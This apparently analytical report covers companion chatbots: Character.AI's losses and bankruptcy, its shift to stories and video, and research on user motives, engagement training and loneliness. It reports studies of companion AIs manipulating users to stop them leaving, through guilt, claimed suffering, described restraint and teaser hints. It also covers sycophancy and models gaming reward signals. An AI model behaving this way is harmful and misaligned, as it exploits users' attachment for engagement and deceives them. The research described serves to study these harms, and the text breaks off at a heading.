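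Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Kentucky sued Character.AI that month, becoming the first state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

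Legal risk probably hurt the company most by making it harder to raise money. A company that spends more than it earns can survive for years if investors keep funding it, as many AI companies do. Rijo interprets the declaration to mean that lawsuits and regulators scared investors away. 杨 reports that 28 potential buyers looked at the company before the bankruptcy and none would take on all of it. Investors can estimate next year's compute bill, but it is much harder to estimate the most that juries might award to families. The company needed so much outside money because its spending exceeded its revenue, and legal risk helps explain why that money ran out in 2026.

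The app's use of characters owned by other companies is a weaker explanation for the losses. In September 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI remove Disney characters, which threatened part of the app's appeal and added to the legal risk. But revenue peaked eleven months later, so the dispute did not stop the business from growing. Disney then offered $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's own intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. That would have covered less than three months of losses at the August rate.

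The effect of losing teenage users is harder to assess. The company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in October 2025, which could explain some of the difference between 20 million users and 12 million. But Rijo points out that Adams did not say whether the 12 million figure dates from before or after the change. The teenagers who left no longer provided advertising views or possible future subscriptions, but they also no longer added to compute costs. If free users cost more than they earned, their departure would have reduced the monthly loss. Total revenue rose in the following months, though the restriction may have slowed that growth. The company's losses were larger in the years before the restriction, so the restriction can't have caused them.

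### Can companionship pay?

Scatter Lab, the maker of Zeta, reports a profit even though its users have long conversations. Koebler's headline, which presents the bankruptcy as evidence that the economics of AI don't work, is therefore too broad, at least for companion products. CHAI has published no profit figure, so the evidence that companion products can be profitable comes mainly from Scatter Lab.

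Each of those two companies takes in about $8.3 million a month, more than 1.5 times Character.AI's peak monthly revenue. Higher revenue explains only part of the difference, because with $8.3 million a month and its own August costs, Character.AI would still have lost $5 million to $6 million. At the 17% profit margin Scatter Lab reported in mid-2025, its costs would be about $7 million a month, half of what Character.AI was spending. Even with costs that low, Character.AI would have lost more than $1 million in its best month for revenue.

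## How do chat, stories and other formats differ, and what do users expect of each?

Companion formats differ mainly in whether users can type freely and whether the exchange ends. Open-ended chat allows free typing and has no set ending. A story offers a few choices and then ends, while a video clip requires no input. In 2025 and 2026, Character.AI added stories, clips, comics and short dramas to its chat service and stopped offering chat to teenagers. Research on its adult users suggests that many who come for entertainment also confide in the characters. No study appears to have compared how people behave in the different formats.

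### What each format involves

In open-ended chat, the user and the model take turns writing. The character may remember earlier sessions and may message the user first, as Lita did.

Character.AI's Stories is the clearest example of the story format. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. The model writes the plot. In the version that TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reviewed, the story stopped at fixed points and the user chose one of three actions. Users can replay a story with different choices and share their endings. The company said Stories would not reuse sensitive content from a teenager's old chats, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*, so a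 character in a story should not bring up sensitive things the teenager told it in a chat.

Group scenes put several characters into one conversation. Australia's eSafety Commissioner notes in *The eSafety Guide* that Character.AI has a group chat that can also include other people. Users may confide less when other people are present, but they can still type as freely as in a private chat.

Clips and character videos work more like social media. A user animates a character with the software and posts the result in a feed for others to watch. The clip doesn't adapt to whoever is watching, and the character can't reply.

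Short dramas combine video with chat. Character.AI's version, called Series, has vertical episodes for phones, and adult viewers can talk to the characters after each one. Every episode has its own chatbot, which has information only about what has already happened on screen, so it can't give away the plot, according to AInauten News' *Character.AI wants a piece of the microdrama pie*.

The table gives the usual design of each format, though individual products vary.

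| Format | Who writes the words | Does it remember the user? | Can it start a conversation? | Is there an ending? | What the operator pays to generate | How it can be sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended chat | User and model in turn | Often, across sessions | Yes, in many products | No | Every reply | Subscriptions, message packs, advertising |
| Story format | Model, from the user's premise and choices | Choices within the story | No | Yes, often several | Every new scene and picture | Subscriptions, paid chapters, advertising |
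| Group scene | Users, and the model for each character | Often, within the group | Possible | Usually not | A reply for each character that speaks | Subscriptions |
| Feed of shared clips | The clip's maker, with the model | No | No | Each clip ends, the feed doesn't | Each clip once, for all viewers | Advertising between clips |
| Character video | Model, from the maker's prompt | No | No | Yes | Each clip, even if only its maker watches | Subscriptions, in-app currency |
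| Short drama with chat | Studio for the episodes, model and viewer for the chat | Only in the chat | Only in the chat | Episodes end, the chat doesn't | Each episode once, then every reply | Paid episodes, subscriptions, advertising |

### What a session costs

No operator appears to have published what a session costs in any of these formats, so we can compare only their cost structures. The cost of a chat grows with every reply. A group scene in which *k* characters answer every message costs about *k* times as much as a chat with one character.

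A story has a limited length, so the operator can work out its cost in advance. Someone who makes five choices, for example, sees six scenes. Writing every possible scene beforehand would be wasteful, because three options at each of five points lead to 364 scenes, including 243 endings, unless branches rejoin. For a ready-made story, the operator can generate each scene when the first player reaches it and reuse it for everyone who later makes the same choices. A premise typed in by a user allows much less reuse.

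Pictures may offset some of the saving. An early version of Stories used one image for the whole narrative, according to TestingCatalog's *Character AI Stories beta introduces genre selection and path selection*, but TechRadar's reviewer found an illustration in every segment. Character.AI says in *Post-training image models for fandom* (2026) that it adapted an open-source image model, Qwen-Image, and could then generate pictures at "a fraction of the cost" of commercial services, but it gives no prices. A short illustrated story could therefore cost more than a text chat of the same length.

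The cost of making a video is spread over its audience. If a clip costs *G* to make and each view earns *a* in advertising, the clip pays for itself after *G*/*a* views, leaving aside delivery costs. *We Made an ‘Off Campus’ Microdrama for $150 Using AI* (Patton, 2026) describes making a spoof of a television show with an AI video tool. At one cent a view, the spoof would earn back its $150 after 15,000 views. Character.AI employs professional writers for its own dramas, which presumably cost far more. An operator that attaches a chatbot to each episode also pays for the chat.

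### How Character.AI moved towards entertainment

Character.AI's founders regarded entertainment as a good first use for a technology that made mistakes. In a 2023 interview, Noam Shazeer argued that an AI friend could launch much sooner than an AI doctor because a doctor had to be accurate, while a friend was entertainment and making things up was a feature. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) quotes the company's stated mission of helping people "connect, learn, and tell stories through interactive entertainment". For its first few years, though, the product was almost entirely chat.

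In 2025 Character.AI added a video generator called AvatarFX, two other video tools called Scenes and Streams, and a feed where users post their clips, according to Sacra's investor note *Character AI pivot to short video*. Sacra thought the feed could let the company sell the kind of advertising that TikTok and YouTube Shorts sell. Character.AI had its first full month of advertising revenue that July, so its move towards entertainment began before it restricted teenagers' chat and had a separate commercial motive.

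On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would phase out open-ended chat for under-18s. Minors could at first chat for two hours a day, and the company planned to lower that limit in the weeks before the November 25 deadline, according to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025). EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that minors could still generate images and read their old chats after the deadline. Fewer than 10% of users gave their age as under 18, according to a news report that aggregoctt reposted as *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, but minors can enter a false birth date.

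Character.AI launched Stories on the day the ban took full effect. It was open to users of all ages, but the company promoted it as an improvement for those under 18, according to a second aggregoctt repost, *Character.AI launches Stories for teens after banning them from chats*. Ten weeks later, on February 4, 2026, the company opened c.ai labs, a site for testing new formats. Ding (2026) reports that Stories was one of the two features available there at launch, and that the company warned that features on the site might change or disappear. The replacement for teenagers' established chat product was therefore still experimental.

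Character.AI added its Books feature in April 2026. Vasipenok (2026), in *Character.AI feature lets you step inside your favorite classic novels*, describes it as a way to play through famous literary works instead of inventing a character and a situation. Gülen (2026), in *Character.AI expands storytelling with Books experience*, says users can follow the original plot or depart from it. Novels that are out of copyright also suited Character.AI because they need no licence, and the company was in a dispute with Disney over borrowed characters.

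Character.AI announced Series in July 2026 with a romance, a horror story and a survival drama. Each had ten episodes of under two minutes, eight of them free and two behind a paywall. Series was modelled on microdramas, which are cheap, fast-moving serials for phones that first became popular in China. One microdrama app, ReelShort, had 38 million downloads from the American App Store in 2025, more than Netflix (Yildirim, 2026, *Character.AI’s Latest Bet Is Microdramas That Talk Back*). According to AInauten News, then-chief executive Karandeep Anand described the shows as human-led work with Hollywood writers, although generative AI produced most of the animation. Minors could watch the shows, but only adults could chat with the characters.

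Comics, which turn users' characters into illustrated stories, came out shortly before mid-September. On September 18, the company announced in *The Next Chapter of Entertainment and Fandom* (2026) that Anand was leaving to become Disney's chief technology officer.

Chat was still central. Ten days after that announcement, and two weeks before filing for bankruptcy, Character.AI released two new free chat styles and a cheaper subscription. One style was for role-play and the other, ShortSqueak, was for brief replies that felt like texting. The company says in *introducing PipSqueak 3, ShortSqueak, and (c.ai) lite* (2026) that users had asked for the feel of its early chat styles.

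### How people received Stories

Character.AI's announcements and the press coverage include no figures for how many teenagers tried Stories, how long they used it or how many came back. The company's September 2026 list of new formats included Books, Series and Comics but not Stories. Stories may have done badly, or the company may simply have preferred to mention newer products.

Most of the available reactions come from adults. TechRadar's reviewer tried a ready-made story about a vampire princess working in a café, liked the pictures and found the choices "a bit restrictive". He compared it to the gamebooks he had read as a teenager and called it a safe substitute for the open-ended chat that teenagers wanted. He thought the company would need something between free chat and a choice of three options. An adult's review is weak evidence of teenagers' tastes, but he identified an obvious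 commercial problem, which is that someone who wants to tell a character about a bad day at school can't do so by choosing from preset plot options.

The company said that it did not impose the ban lightly and that the ban was right given the questions people had raised about how teenagers should use the technology, according to The American Bazaar. It also cited inquiries from regulators. Anand told *The New York Times* that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", and that there were better ways to serve them.

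YPulse reports that safety advocates took Stories as "an admission" that the company's products had been unsafe for young people from the beginning. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the ban a good first step. But she objected that the company hadn't addressed how suddenly losing a companion affects young users, or the design features that foster emotional dependence, which affect adults too.

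Jain's objection about design is the stronger one. A company can remove a feature as a precaution without admitting that it was always dangerous, so the ban alone doesn't prove the advocates' claim. But Character.AI left free typing, lasting characters and endless conversation in place for adults. If those features cause dependence, adults are at risk too. Research on wellbeing would have to show whether they do.

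### Products that began as fiction

AI Dungeon, a text adventure that Nick Walton released in 2019, grew out of games rather than companionship. The player types any action and the model narrates what happens next. Walton told Publishers Weekly (2020) that traditional games limit players because a developer has to make every piece by hand, and making a new version of the world for every major decision "just becomes too expensive". A model can fill in the details as the player goes. He hoped publishers would license the technology so that readers could have endless adventures in the worlds of their favourite novels. Character.AI offered something similar with Books six years later.

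AI Dungeon is fiction, but the player can type anything and the adventure need not end, so in those respects it is more like open-ended chat than Stories. Its narrator describes a world, whereas a companion speaks to the user as a character. But a chat app can easily host a narrator too. Character.AI users built their own text adventure, "Isekai narrator", which is one of the ten most used characters in Lee and Joseph's data, with 210 million chats. It opens by telling the user that they have found themselves in a dark space after a mysterious event.

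Zeta also presents its characters as material for stories that users make up with the model. Its users still spend a long time chatting, so describing an app as fiction evidently doesn't keep people from using it at length. People might spend less time on a product with fixed plots and endings, but Zeta's conversations are open-ended.

### Why people say they use companions

People often say they started using companion chatbots out of curiosity or for fun. In *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of active users, about 31% of the reasons given for starting involved exploring the technology and 26% involved entertainment. Among reasons for continuing, those shares fell to 21% and 24%. The researchers concluded that practical and emotional benefits mattered more once people had settled into using a chatbot.

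How many users report companionship depends on how researchers ask. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their one main reason for using chatbots, but when describing the relationship in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". So did 46.8% of those who had not chosen companionship as their main reason.

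Both answers can be true, because a person can open the app mainly for amusement and also think of the character as a friend. More than two fifths of the participants described their chatbot relationship in ways that fitted several categories.

The researchers also examined 4,664 chat sessions that 237 of the participants donated. They found emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. About 80% of people who said they mainly wanted entertainment had some conversations involving emotional support.

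These percentages probably overstate how often people were confiding. The researchers used language models to summarise and sort the chats, and a model can fail to distinguish a user's own sadness from a sad scene in a role-play. If a user writes as a wounded knight and the character comforts the knight, the model may classify the session as emotional support. The researchers note that companion-like talk can be part of a narrative.

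Two of the study's figures are also hard to reconcile. The researchers report that 92.9% of the people who donated chats had at least one companionship conversation, but only 47.8% of those who hadn't named companionship as their main use did. Both figures can be true of the same group only if at least 86% of the donors had named companionship, compared with 11.8% of the full sample. The researchers may have used different denominators, and it is safer to rely on the survey answers than on these two figures.

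A follow-up survey suggests that companionship becomes more common among people who keep using chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 439 people again after an average of 12 months. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the share who described them in companionship terms rose from 52% (173 people) to 66% (217). People who used chatbots more intensively at the start also tended to use them more for companionship later, even after the researchers accounted for their initial companionship use.

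The rise doesn't show that a typical new user will come to see a character as a friend, because it covers only people who kept using Character.AI. Of those who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped. The company was also adding new formats during the study, which ran from September 2024 to May 2026, and the results don't separate people who mostly chatted from people who also used Stories or the feed.

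Users who come for companionship can be important to an operator even when they are few. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined conversations with Zo, a chatbot that Microsoft ran in the late 2010s. Companionship was the main motive for only 9.2% of users, but on average these users had the most sessions and exchanged the most messages in total. Some talked about depression or being bullied, and reacted strongly when Zo contradicted itself or seemed to insult them. Zo was much simpler than current companions, so the exact share may not apply to them.

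### What the marketing promises

Character.AI has marketed itself as "AI that feels alive", according to the eSafety Commissioner. That phrase could reasonably lead a user to expect a character with moods, continuity and some interest in the user. Character.AI's Google Play listing (2026) promises characters that remember past conversations and free, unlimited chat. It also calls the product "interactive entertainment" and mentions plot twists and novel-writing.

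These messages encourage different expectations. People expect a friend to remember them and not to vanish when a company changes its software. They don't expect this of a novel, which they expect to end. Character.AI offers both friendship and fiction in one app and leaves users to decide which they are getting. Replika is more consistent. Lee and Joseph quote marketing text that offers an "empathetic friend" who is always ready to chat.

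The company used the same mixture to sell Series, which it presents as television. In the announcement that Yildirim quotes, it said its dramas differed from others because "the Characters do not disappear when the episode ends". It promised viewers a deeper connection with the characters, and said its studio would learn from the chats which characters and stories people wanted more of.

Users' complaints suggest what they had come to expect. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* describes a revolt by Reddit users over advertisements, usage limits, stricter safety filters and a smaller choice of models. These users wanted the company to stop altering their chats. Forum posts overrepresent angry users, but the company later promised to bring back the feel of its old chat styles, which suggests it had heard similar requests.

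### Do people confide in characters they know are fictional?

In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 60.8% of the conversations in which users disclosed a lot about themselves concerned emotional distress, 18.0% concerned suicidal thoughts and 17.5% concerned substance use. One user recalled foster parents who had called them "bad" and anxiously asked whether the chatbot could become a "pretend parent". The request shows that a person can understand that a relationship is make-believe and still bring a real need to it.

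The most popular characters on Character.AI mix fiction with intimacy. Lee and Joseph collected 2.1 million English greetings, the opening lines that creators write for their characters. They linked between 25.5% and 53.8% of the characters to an existing fandom, depending on how strictly they counted. Most of the top ten characters by use came from anime and games or were stock figures such as a billionaire and a bully. But the ninth, with 197 million chats, was "Psychologist", who opens with "What brings you here today?" The tenth was Itoshi Rin, a footballer from the anime *Blue Lock*, who has been dating the user for a while, according to his greeting.

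These counts measure how much people used a character, not what they believed. Some people may have talked to "Psychologist" as a joke or to rehearse a scene. Lee and Joseph found emotional support, including venting and therapy, among the 15 most used themes across the site, so the character was not an isolated case. Their sample started with creators featured on the home page and expanded through the accounts they followed, so it favours well-connected users.

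People can confide without believing that anyone is listening, as they have long done in diaries. Lee and Joseph cite research in which people who used AI for mental health support ranged from seeing it as an inanimate thing, like a diary, to seeing it as fully conscious. Some users also confided in ELIZA, a far simpler program than today's AI.

Belief may still affect how attached people become. Lee and Joseph also cite studies in which Replika users were more attached, sometimes to the point of dependence, when they saw the chatbot as more human-like. A fictional frame could therefore reduce attachment for some people, though attachment might also lead users to see their companion as more human. Character.AI has long used notices in its chats to tell users to treat what characters say as fiction. The confiding that Zhang and colleagues found happened on that service, so the notices don't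 prevent it, though it might be more common without them.

It is unclear whether moving someone from chat to a story changes what they expect of a character. Stories leaves little room for confiding, since the user mostly picks from a list, but a teenager could still become attached to the character or take the same troubles to another chatbot. Researchers could randomly assign people to chat with a character or play a story with the same one, then compare how often they returned, what they disclosed and whether they saw the character as a friend. Character.AI could also have made a less controlled comparison by following its teenage users before and after its ban on November 25, 2025, but it has not published such an analysis.

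## Does the way a companion earns money change how it treats its users?

It probably does, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have found manipulative messages in popular companion apps, and two operators have published papers on training chatbots to keep people engaged. None of this work tests whether changing how an app earns money changes what its characters write.

The argument is that an operator's revenue depends on what users do, such as sending messages, renewing a subscription or buying gifts, so the operator measures that behaviour and adjusts the product to get more of it. Some adjustments that work, such as making people feel guilty for leaving, are bad for users.

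### What each revenue method rewards

Revenue methods differ most in what a longer conversation is worth to the operator.

| Revenue method | Effect of an extra message on profit | What the operator has reason to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Lowers it by the compute cost | Enough attachment to renew, but short chats |
| Message packs | Raises it if the price exceeds the compute cost | Long chats and replies that call for an answer |
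| Advertising | Raises it if advertising income exceeds the compute cost | More time in the app and frequent visits |
| Paid romance and gifts | Lowers it slightly, unless it leads to a purchase | Rapid intimacy, with a charge for the next stage |
| Bundle with an assistant | Lowers it by the compute cost | Enough attachment to keep the whole plan |

An operator that charges a flat subscription has little reason to prolong a chat, but it still profits when users become attached and keep paying. It is therefore most tempted to manipulate them when they are about to cancel.

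Operators also pursue engagement that loses money. Character.AI's then chief executive publicised that its users spent 80 minutes a day on the service, although a typical free user probably cost the company more than they brought in. Long sessions can impress investors and might later bring in advertising income. An operator's current profit per message therefore only partly predicts what it will encourage.

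### How operators train for engagement

CHAI gave an unusually direct account of this training early on. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with a chatbot fine-tuned on novels. They left it unchanged and added a reward model, a smaller program that scores possible replies. They built and used it in three stages:

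1. They labelled replies in past chats according to what the user did next. A reply counted as engaging if, for example, the user kept writing.
2. They trained the reward model to predict those labels.
3. For each new message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the user the one with the highest score.

The team then ran a 30-day A/B test that gave different groups of new users different versions of the chatbot. One reward model predicted whether the user would keep writing. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing a button for a new one, and a third predicted both. The table compares the chatbot with each reward model to the same chatbot without one.

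| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version trained for long conversations produced the longest ones but the smallest gain in returning users. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but they suggest how revenue could affect training. An operator selling flat subscriptions might train for accepted replies, which kept many more users and barely lengthened their chats. An operator paid per message would do better with the combined target. If returning users start the same number of conversations whichever version they use, that target raises total messages on day 30 by about 52%, compared with 39% for training on length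 alone.

CHAI kept drafting four replies rather than 16 because of compute costs. Drafting 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but each doubling of the number of drafts also doubled the cost of generating them.

CHAI's follow-up paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), moved further towards measuring time by adding a measure of average time spent per visiting user. It describes retention as useful but possibly not what a company really wants to know. CHAI's July 2026 announcement, made while Apple was reviewing its app, was about safety instead.

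Meta has trained companion characters for engagement on a larger scale. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the models behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which they "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". After the public launch in July 2024, they tested eight versions for a week each, and seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much users interacted with them.

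In training, Meta's reward model rated the failed version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The failed version had learned to produce replies that scored well with the reward model instead of replies that people liked. Meta afterwards tried to keep the share of comparisons won by a new version below 65%.

Users would probably welcome some of Meta's changes. Characters broke their persona instructions in 26.6% of test cases in an early version and 5.8% in a later one, and they lectured people less. An operator can raise engagement by making a better product, so training for engagement is not harmful in itself. But the A/B tests at both companies measured engagement, not whether people were better off.

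### How training on approval can go wrong

An operator can also train a model on signs of approval, such as heart reactions. The model may then learn whatever happens to accompany the hearts, even though this approach sounds safer than training for long chats. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened with Meta AI, a general assistant. The team trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used it alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

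Giving heart reactions the most weight in training raised the number of hearts by 28% and lowered the model's helpfulness score by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely to have one in the training data. The model learned to write goodbyes whether or not the user had finished. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept replying with farewells.

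That fault shortened conversations, so it wouldn't help a company sell messages. But it shows how a model can become manipulative through training without anyone intending it. If the operator rewards replies that get another message, the same process could train the model to avoid goodbyes.

Flattery can develop in the same way. If people tend to approve of replies that take the user's side, even when the user describes sending a cruel text to a friend, a model trained on their reactions will take the user's side more often. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' wellbeing, describes the result as a confusion between comforting someone and endorsing what they believe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving someone.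 People also trusted the flattering models more, so their approval is a poor way to detect flattery.

Nie and colleagues noticed that users of Meta's characters tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery was common. The team therefore used thumbs-up predictions only to help select training examples, not as a direct target of reinforcement learning.

Companion operators face a harder version of this problem because warmth is much of what they sell. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by about 11 points when the user had stated a belief.

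### What happens when users say goodbye

The most direct evidence of tactics that work against users comes from research on farewells. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell. The share was more than half in some of the longest chats.

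The researchers then collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user and exchange four messages with a character, and then they sent a stock line such as "I think I'll log off now". None of the farewells came from actual customers, although the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells".

Two coders judged that 37.4% of the replies from PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI and CHAI were manipulative. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were. The manipulative replies used six tactics, sometimes more than one at once:

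- suggesting that the user was leaving too soon (34%)
- implying that the character would suffer if left alone (21%)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user would miss (16%)
- describing restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%)

To test whether these tactics keep people talking, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. The companion sent either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 American adults read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

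| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint at something missed | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Character would suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The most effective was the hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which increased messages by more than 14 times the neutral average. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra messages, but anger helped explain them after all five tactics, often because people wrote back to object.

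Many participants who kept writing were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of these conversations and found that three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. More than two fifths replied politely, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. Another experiment, with 1,160 adults, found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

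Threatening restraint or claiming to suffer made people more likely to say they would quit and criticise the app, and to think the fictional company deserved to be sued. The hint had no significant effect on any of these, so an operator that ran its own A/B tests would have good reason to keep the hint and drop the other two tactics.

In these experiments, paid participants said goodbye once to an unfamiliar companion, and the hint kept them in the chat for less than a minute and a half longer on average. Anyone promised "one more thing" is likely to ask what it is. A companion that does this every night is a larger worry, but the experiments did not test that.

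The hint's value to an operator depends on how the app charges. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that a message sells for two cents and a reply costs a tenth of a cent. The 3.4 extra messages would bring in about six cents of profit from someone paying per message. With a flat subscription, they would cost the operator about a third of a cent and bring in no revenue unless they made the user more likely to renew.

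### Paying for closeness

Some apps charge for stages of the relationship. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. A researcher used each app without paying, then bought in-app currency and a subscription. Annotators recorded 276 examples of dark patterns, designs that benefit the operator at the user's expense, intentionally or not.

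Companion apps commonly withhold something personal until the user pays. Paradot told the researcher it was creating memories, but when the researcher clicked to see them, it offered an upgrade. All five apps revealed the charge for some features only after the user had started using them.

Linky, Paradot and Replika give the relationship a level, as a game would. Certain actions raise the level, which unlocks features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. All three also give users free currency the first time they open the app each day. Like a streak, which counts consecutive days of use, this rewards daily use. Linky put the reward on its subscription screen, so users had to see the offer to collect it.

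Users can also buy things for the character. In Replika, the character responds happily to these purchases and appears in the background of subscription screens. Linky sells random draws of cards, some rarer than others. Rauh and colleagues describe this as a gambling mechanism.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's asked why the user wanted to cancel "our chats". The team sent only one such message per app, so the test doesn't measure how often the characters reply this way.

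The audit covered what new users see but did not measure what users later spent. Ordinary mobile games use many of the same devices, and the annotators sometimes disagreed about where to draw the line between marketing and manipulation. But these designs are easier to trace to revenue than a clingy goodbye, because a model might produce a plea to stay by accident, while someone had to decide to put a daily reward on a payment screen.

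### Is the revenue method to blame?

The farewell study gives mixed support to the idea that advertising encourages manipulation. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertisements and had the highest rates of manipulative replies, at 59% and 57%. CHAI also carried advertisements, but its rate was 13.5%, lower than that of Replika (31%) or Character.AI (26.5%), neither of which had them at the time. The study covered only six apps, which also differed in their models, characters and audiences, so it cannot isolate the effect of advertising.

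CHAI's low rate of manipulative replies to farewells fits the argument poorly, because the company had openly trained its chatbot for longer conversations. However, its models may have changed considerably between 2023 and the audit, and a chatbot can also keep people talking by being interesting. Character.AI also fits poorly, because it had little to gain from longer chats before it sold advertising, yet more than a quarter of its replies to farewells were manipulative.

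Another possible explanation is that language models imitate the fiction and human conversation they learn from, in which lovers plead, sulk and threaten. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a study of 16 young adults, tried to leave a possessive character on Character.AI, and it threatened suicide. Another user had based that character on someone in a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the role. A second participant told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying. The reply expressed worry that he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

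De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the farewells come from training, from operators' instructions or from the models' own tendencies. Imitation and profit could also both contribute. A model might produce a plea because it was trained on many love stories, and an operator might keep that version because it did well in an A/B test, without anyone deciding to manipulate users.

None of these studies compares the same companion under two revenue methods. An operator could run that comparison by randomly assigning new users to either a flat subscription or message packs, then letting each version adapt to what earned the most. Outsiders could get a rougher answer by repeating the farewell audit on Character.AI, which introduced advertising after the first audit. The company has also changed its models since then, so a higher rate in the repeat audit would not prove that advertising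 caused the increase.

### Do users and app stores keep manipulation in check?

An operator that annoys its users may lose them. The ratings of Jessie's cruder replies support this, and so does CHAI's finding that replies people accepted increased retention more than replies that just kept them writing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who noticed flattery and went back to using the chatbot only for practical tasks. Many thought the flattery was a deliberate business decision.

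But people have to notice a tactic before they can punish it, and they mostly didn't punish hints that they were missing something. Attachment can also keep people from leaving when they want to. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* wanted to give up the companion app Kindroid but went back because its characters seemed so lifelike. Another began to doubt her decision to delete Replika after the character said goodbye.

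App stores and advertisers can also put pressure on companion apps. Apple has made AI apps change their content and billing, and some advertisers avoid companion products. App stores and advertisers can probably spot an explicit image or a misleading price more easily than a manipulative line in a private chat. Even the easily spotted designs have survived, since the five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined were among the most popular of their kind on Google Play. One of them, HiWaifu, evidently still had advertisers, because it played a full-screen video advertisement every time the researcher opened a chat.

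The best defence of paid companionship is that many people think it is worth the money. One participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said his companion helped his mental health because they could talk about being autistic, and that "the $40 is worth it". Another chose Kindroid because it offered explicit images that other apps did not. Spending money on a companion, like spending it on a hobby, does not prove exploitation. The defence is weaker for tactics that people did not choose and do not enjoy. Participants who stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing the chat any more than that group did.

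## Do companion products make people lonelier or dependent?

Talking to an AI companion can ease loneliness in the short term, but trials lasting two to four weeks have found no lasting benefit. The largest trial found that people become more attached to a chatbot that behaves as if it wants a relationship. It is still unclear whether companion apps make their users lonelier, because most studies linking companion use to loneliness can't show which came first.

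### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Loneliness is the gap a person perceives between the social connection they want and what they have, so someone with many friends can be lonely. A user is emotionally dependent on a companion if they find it hard to cut down and relying on it causes distress or takes the place of other parts of their life. Displacement is the loss of time with other people, which can happen to someone who feels neither lonely nor dependent. Acute harm is a crisis such as self-harm.

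Loneliness and dependence can move in opposite directions. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of chatbot users, called "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but scored higher on problematic use. An operator that surveyed users only about loneliness would count this group as a success.

### How researchers measure dependence

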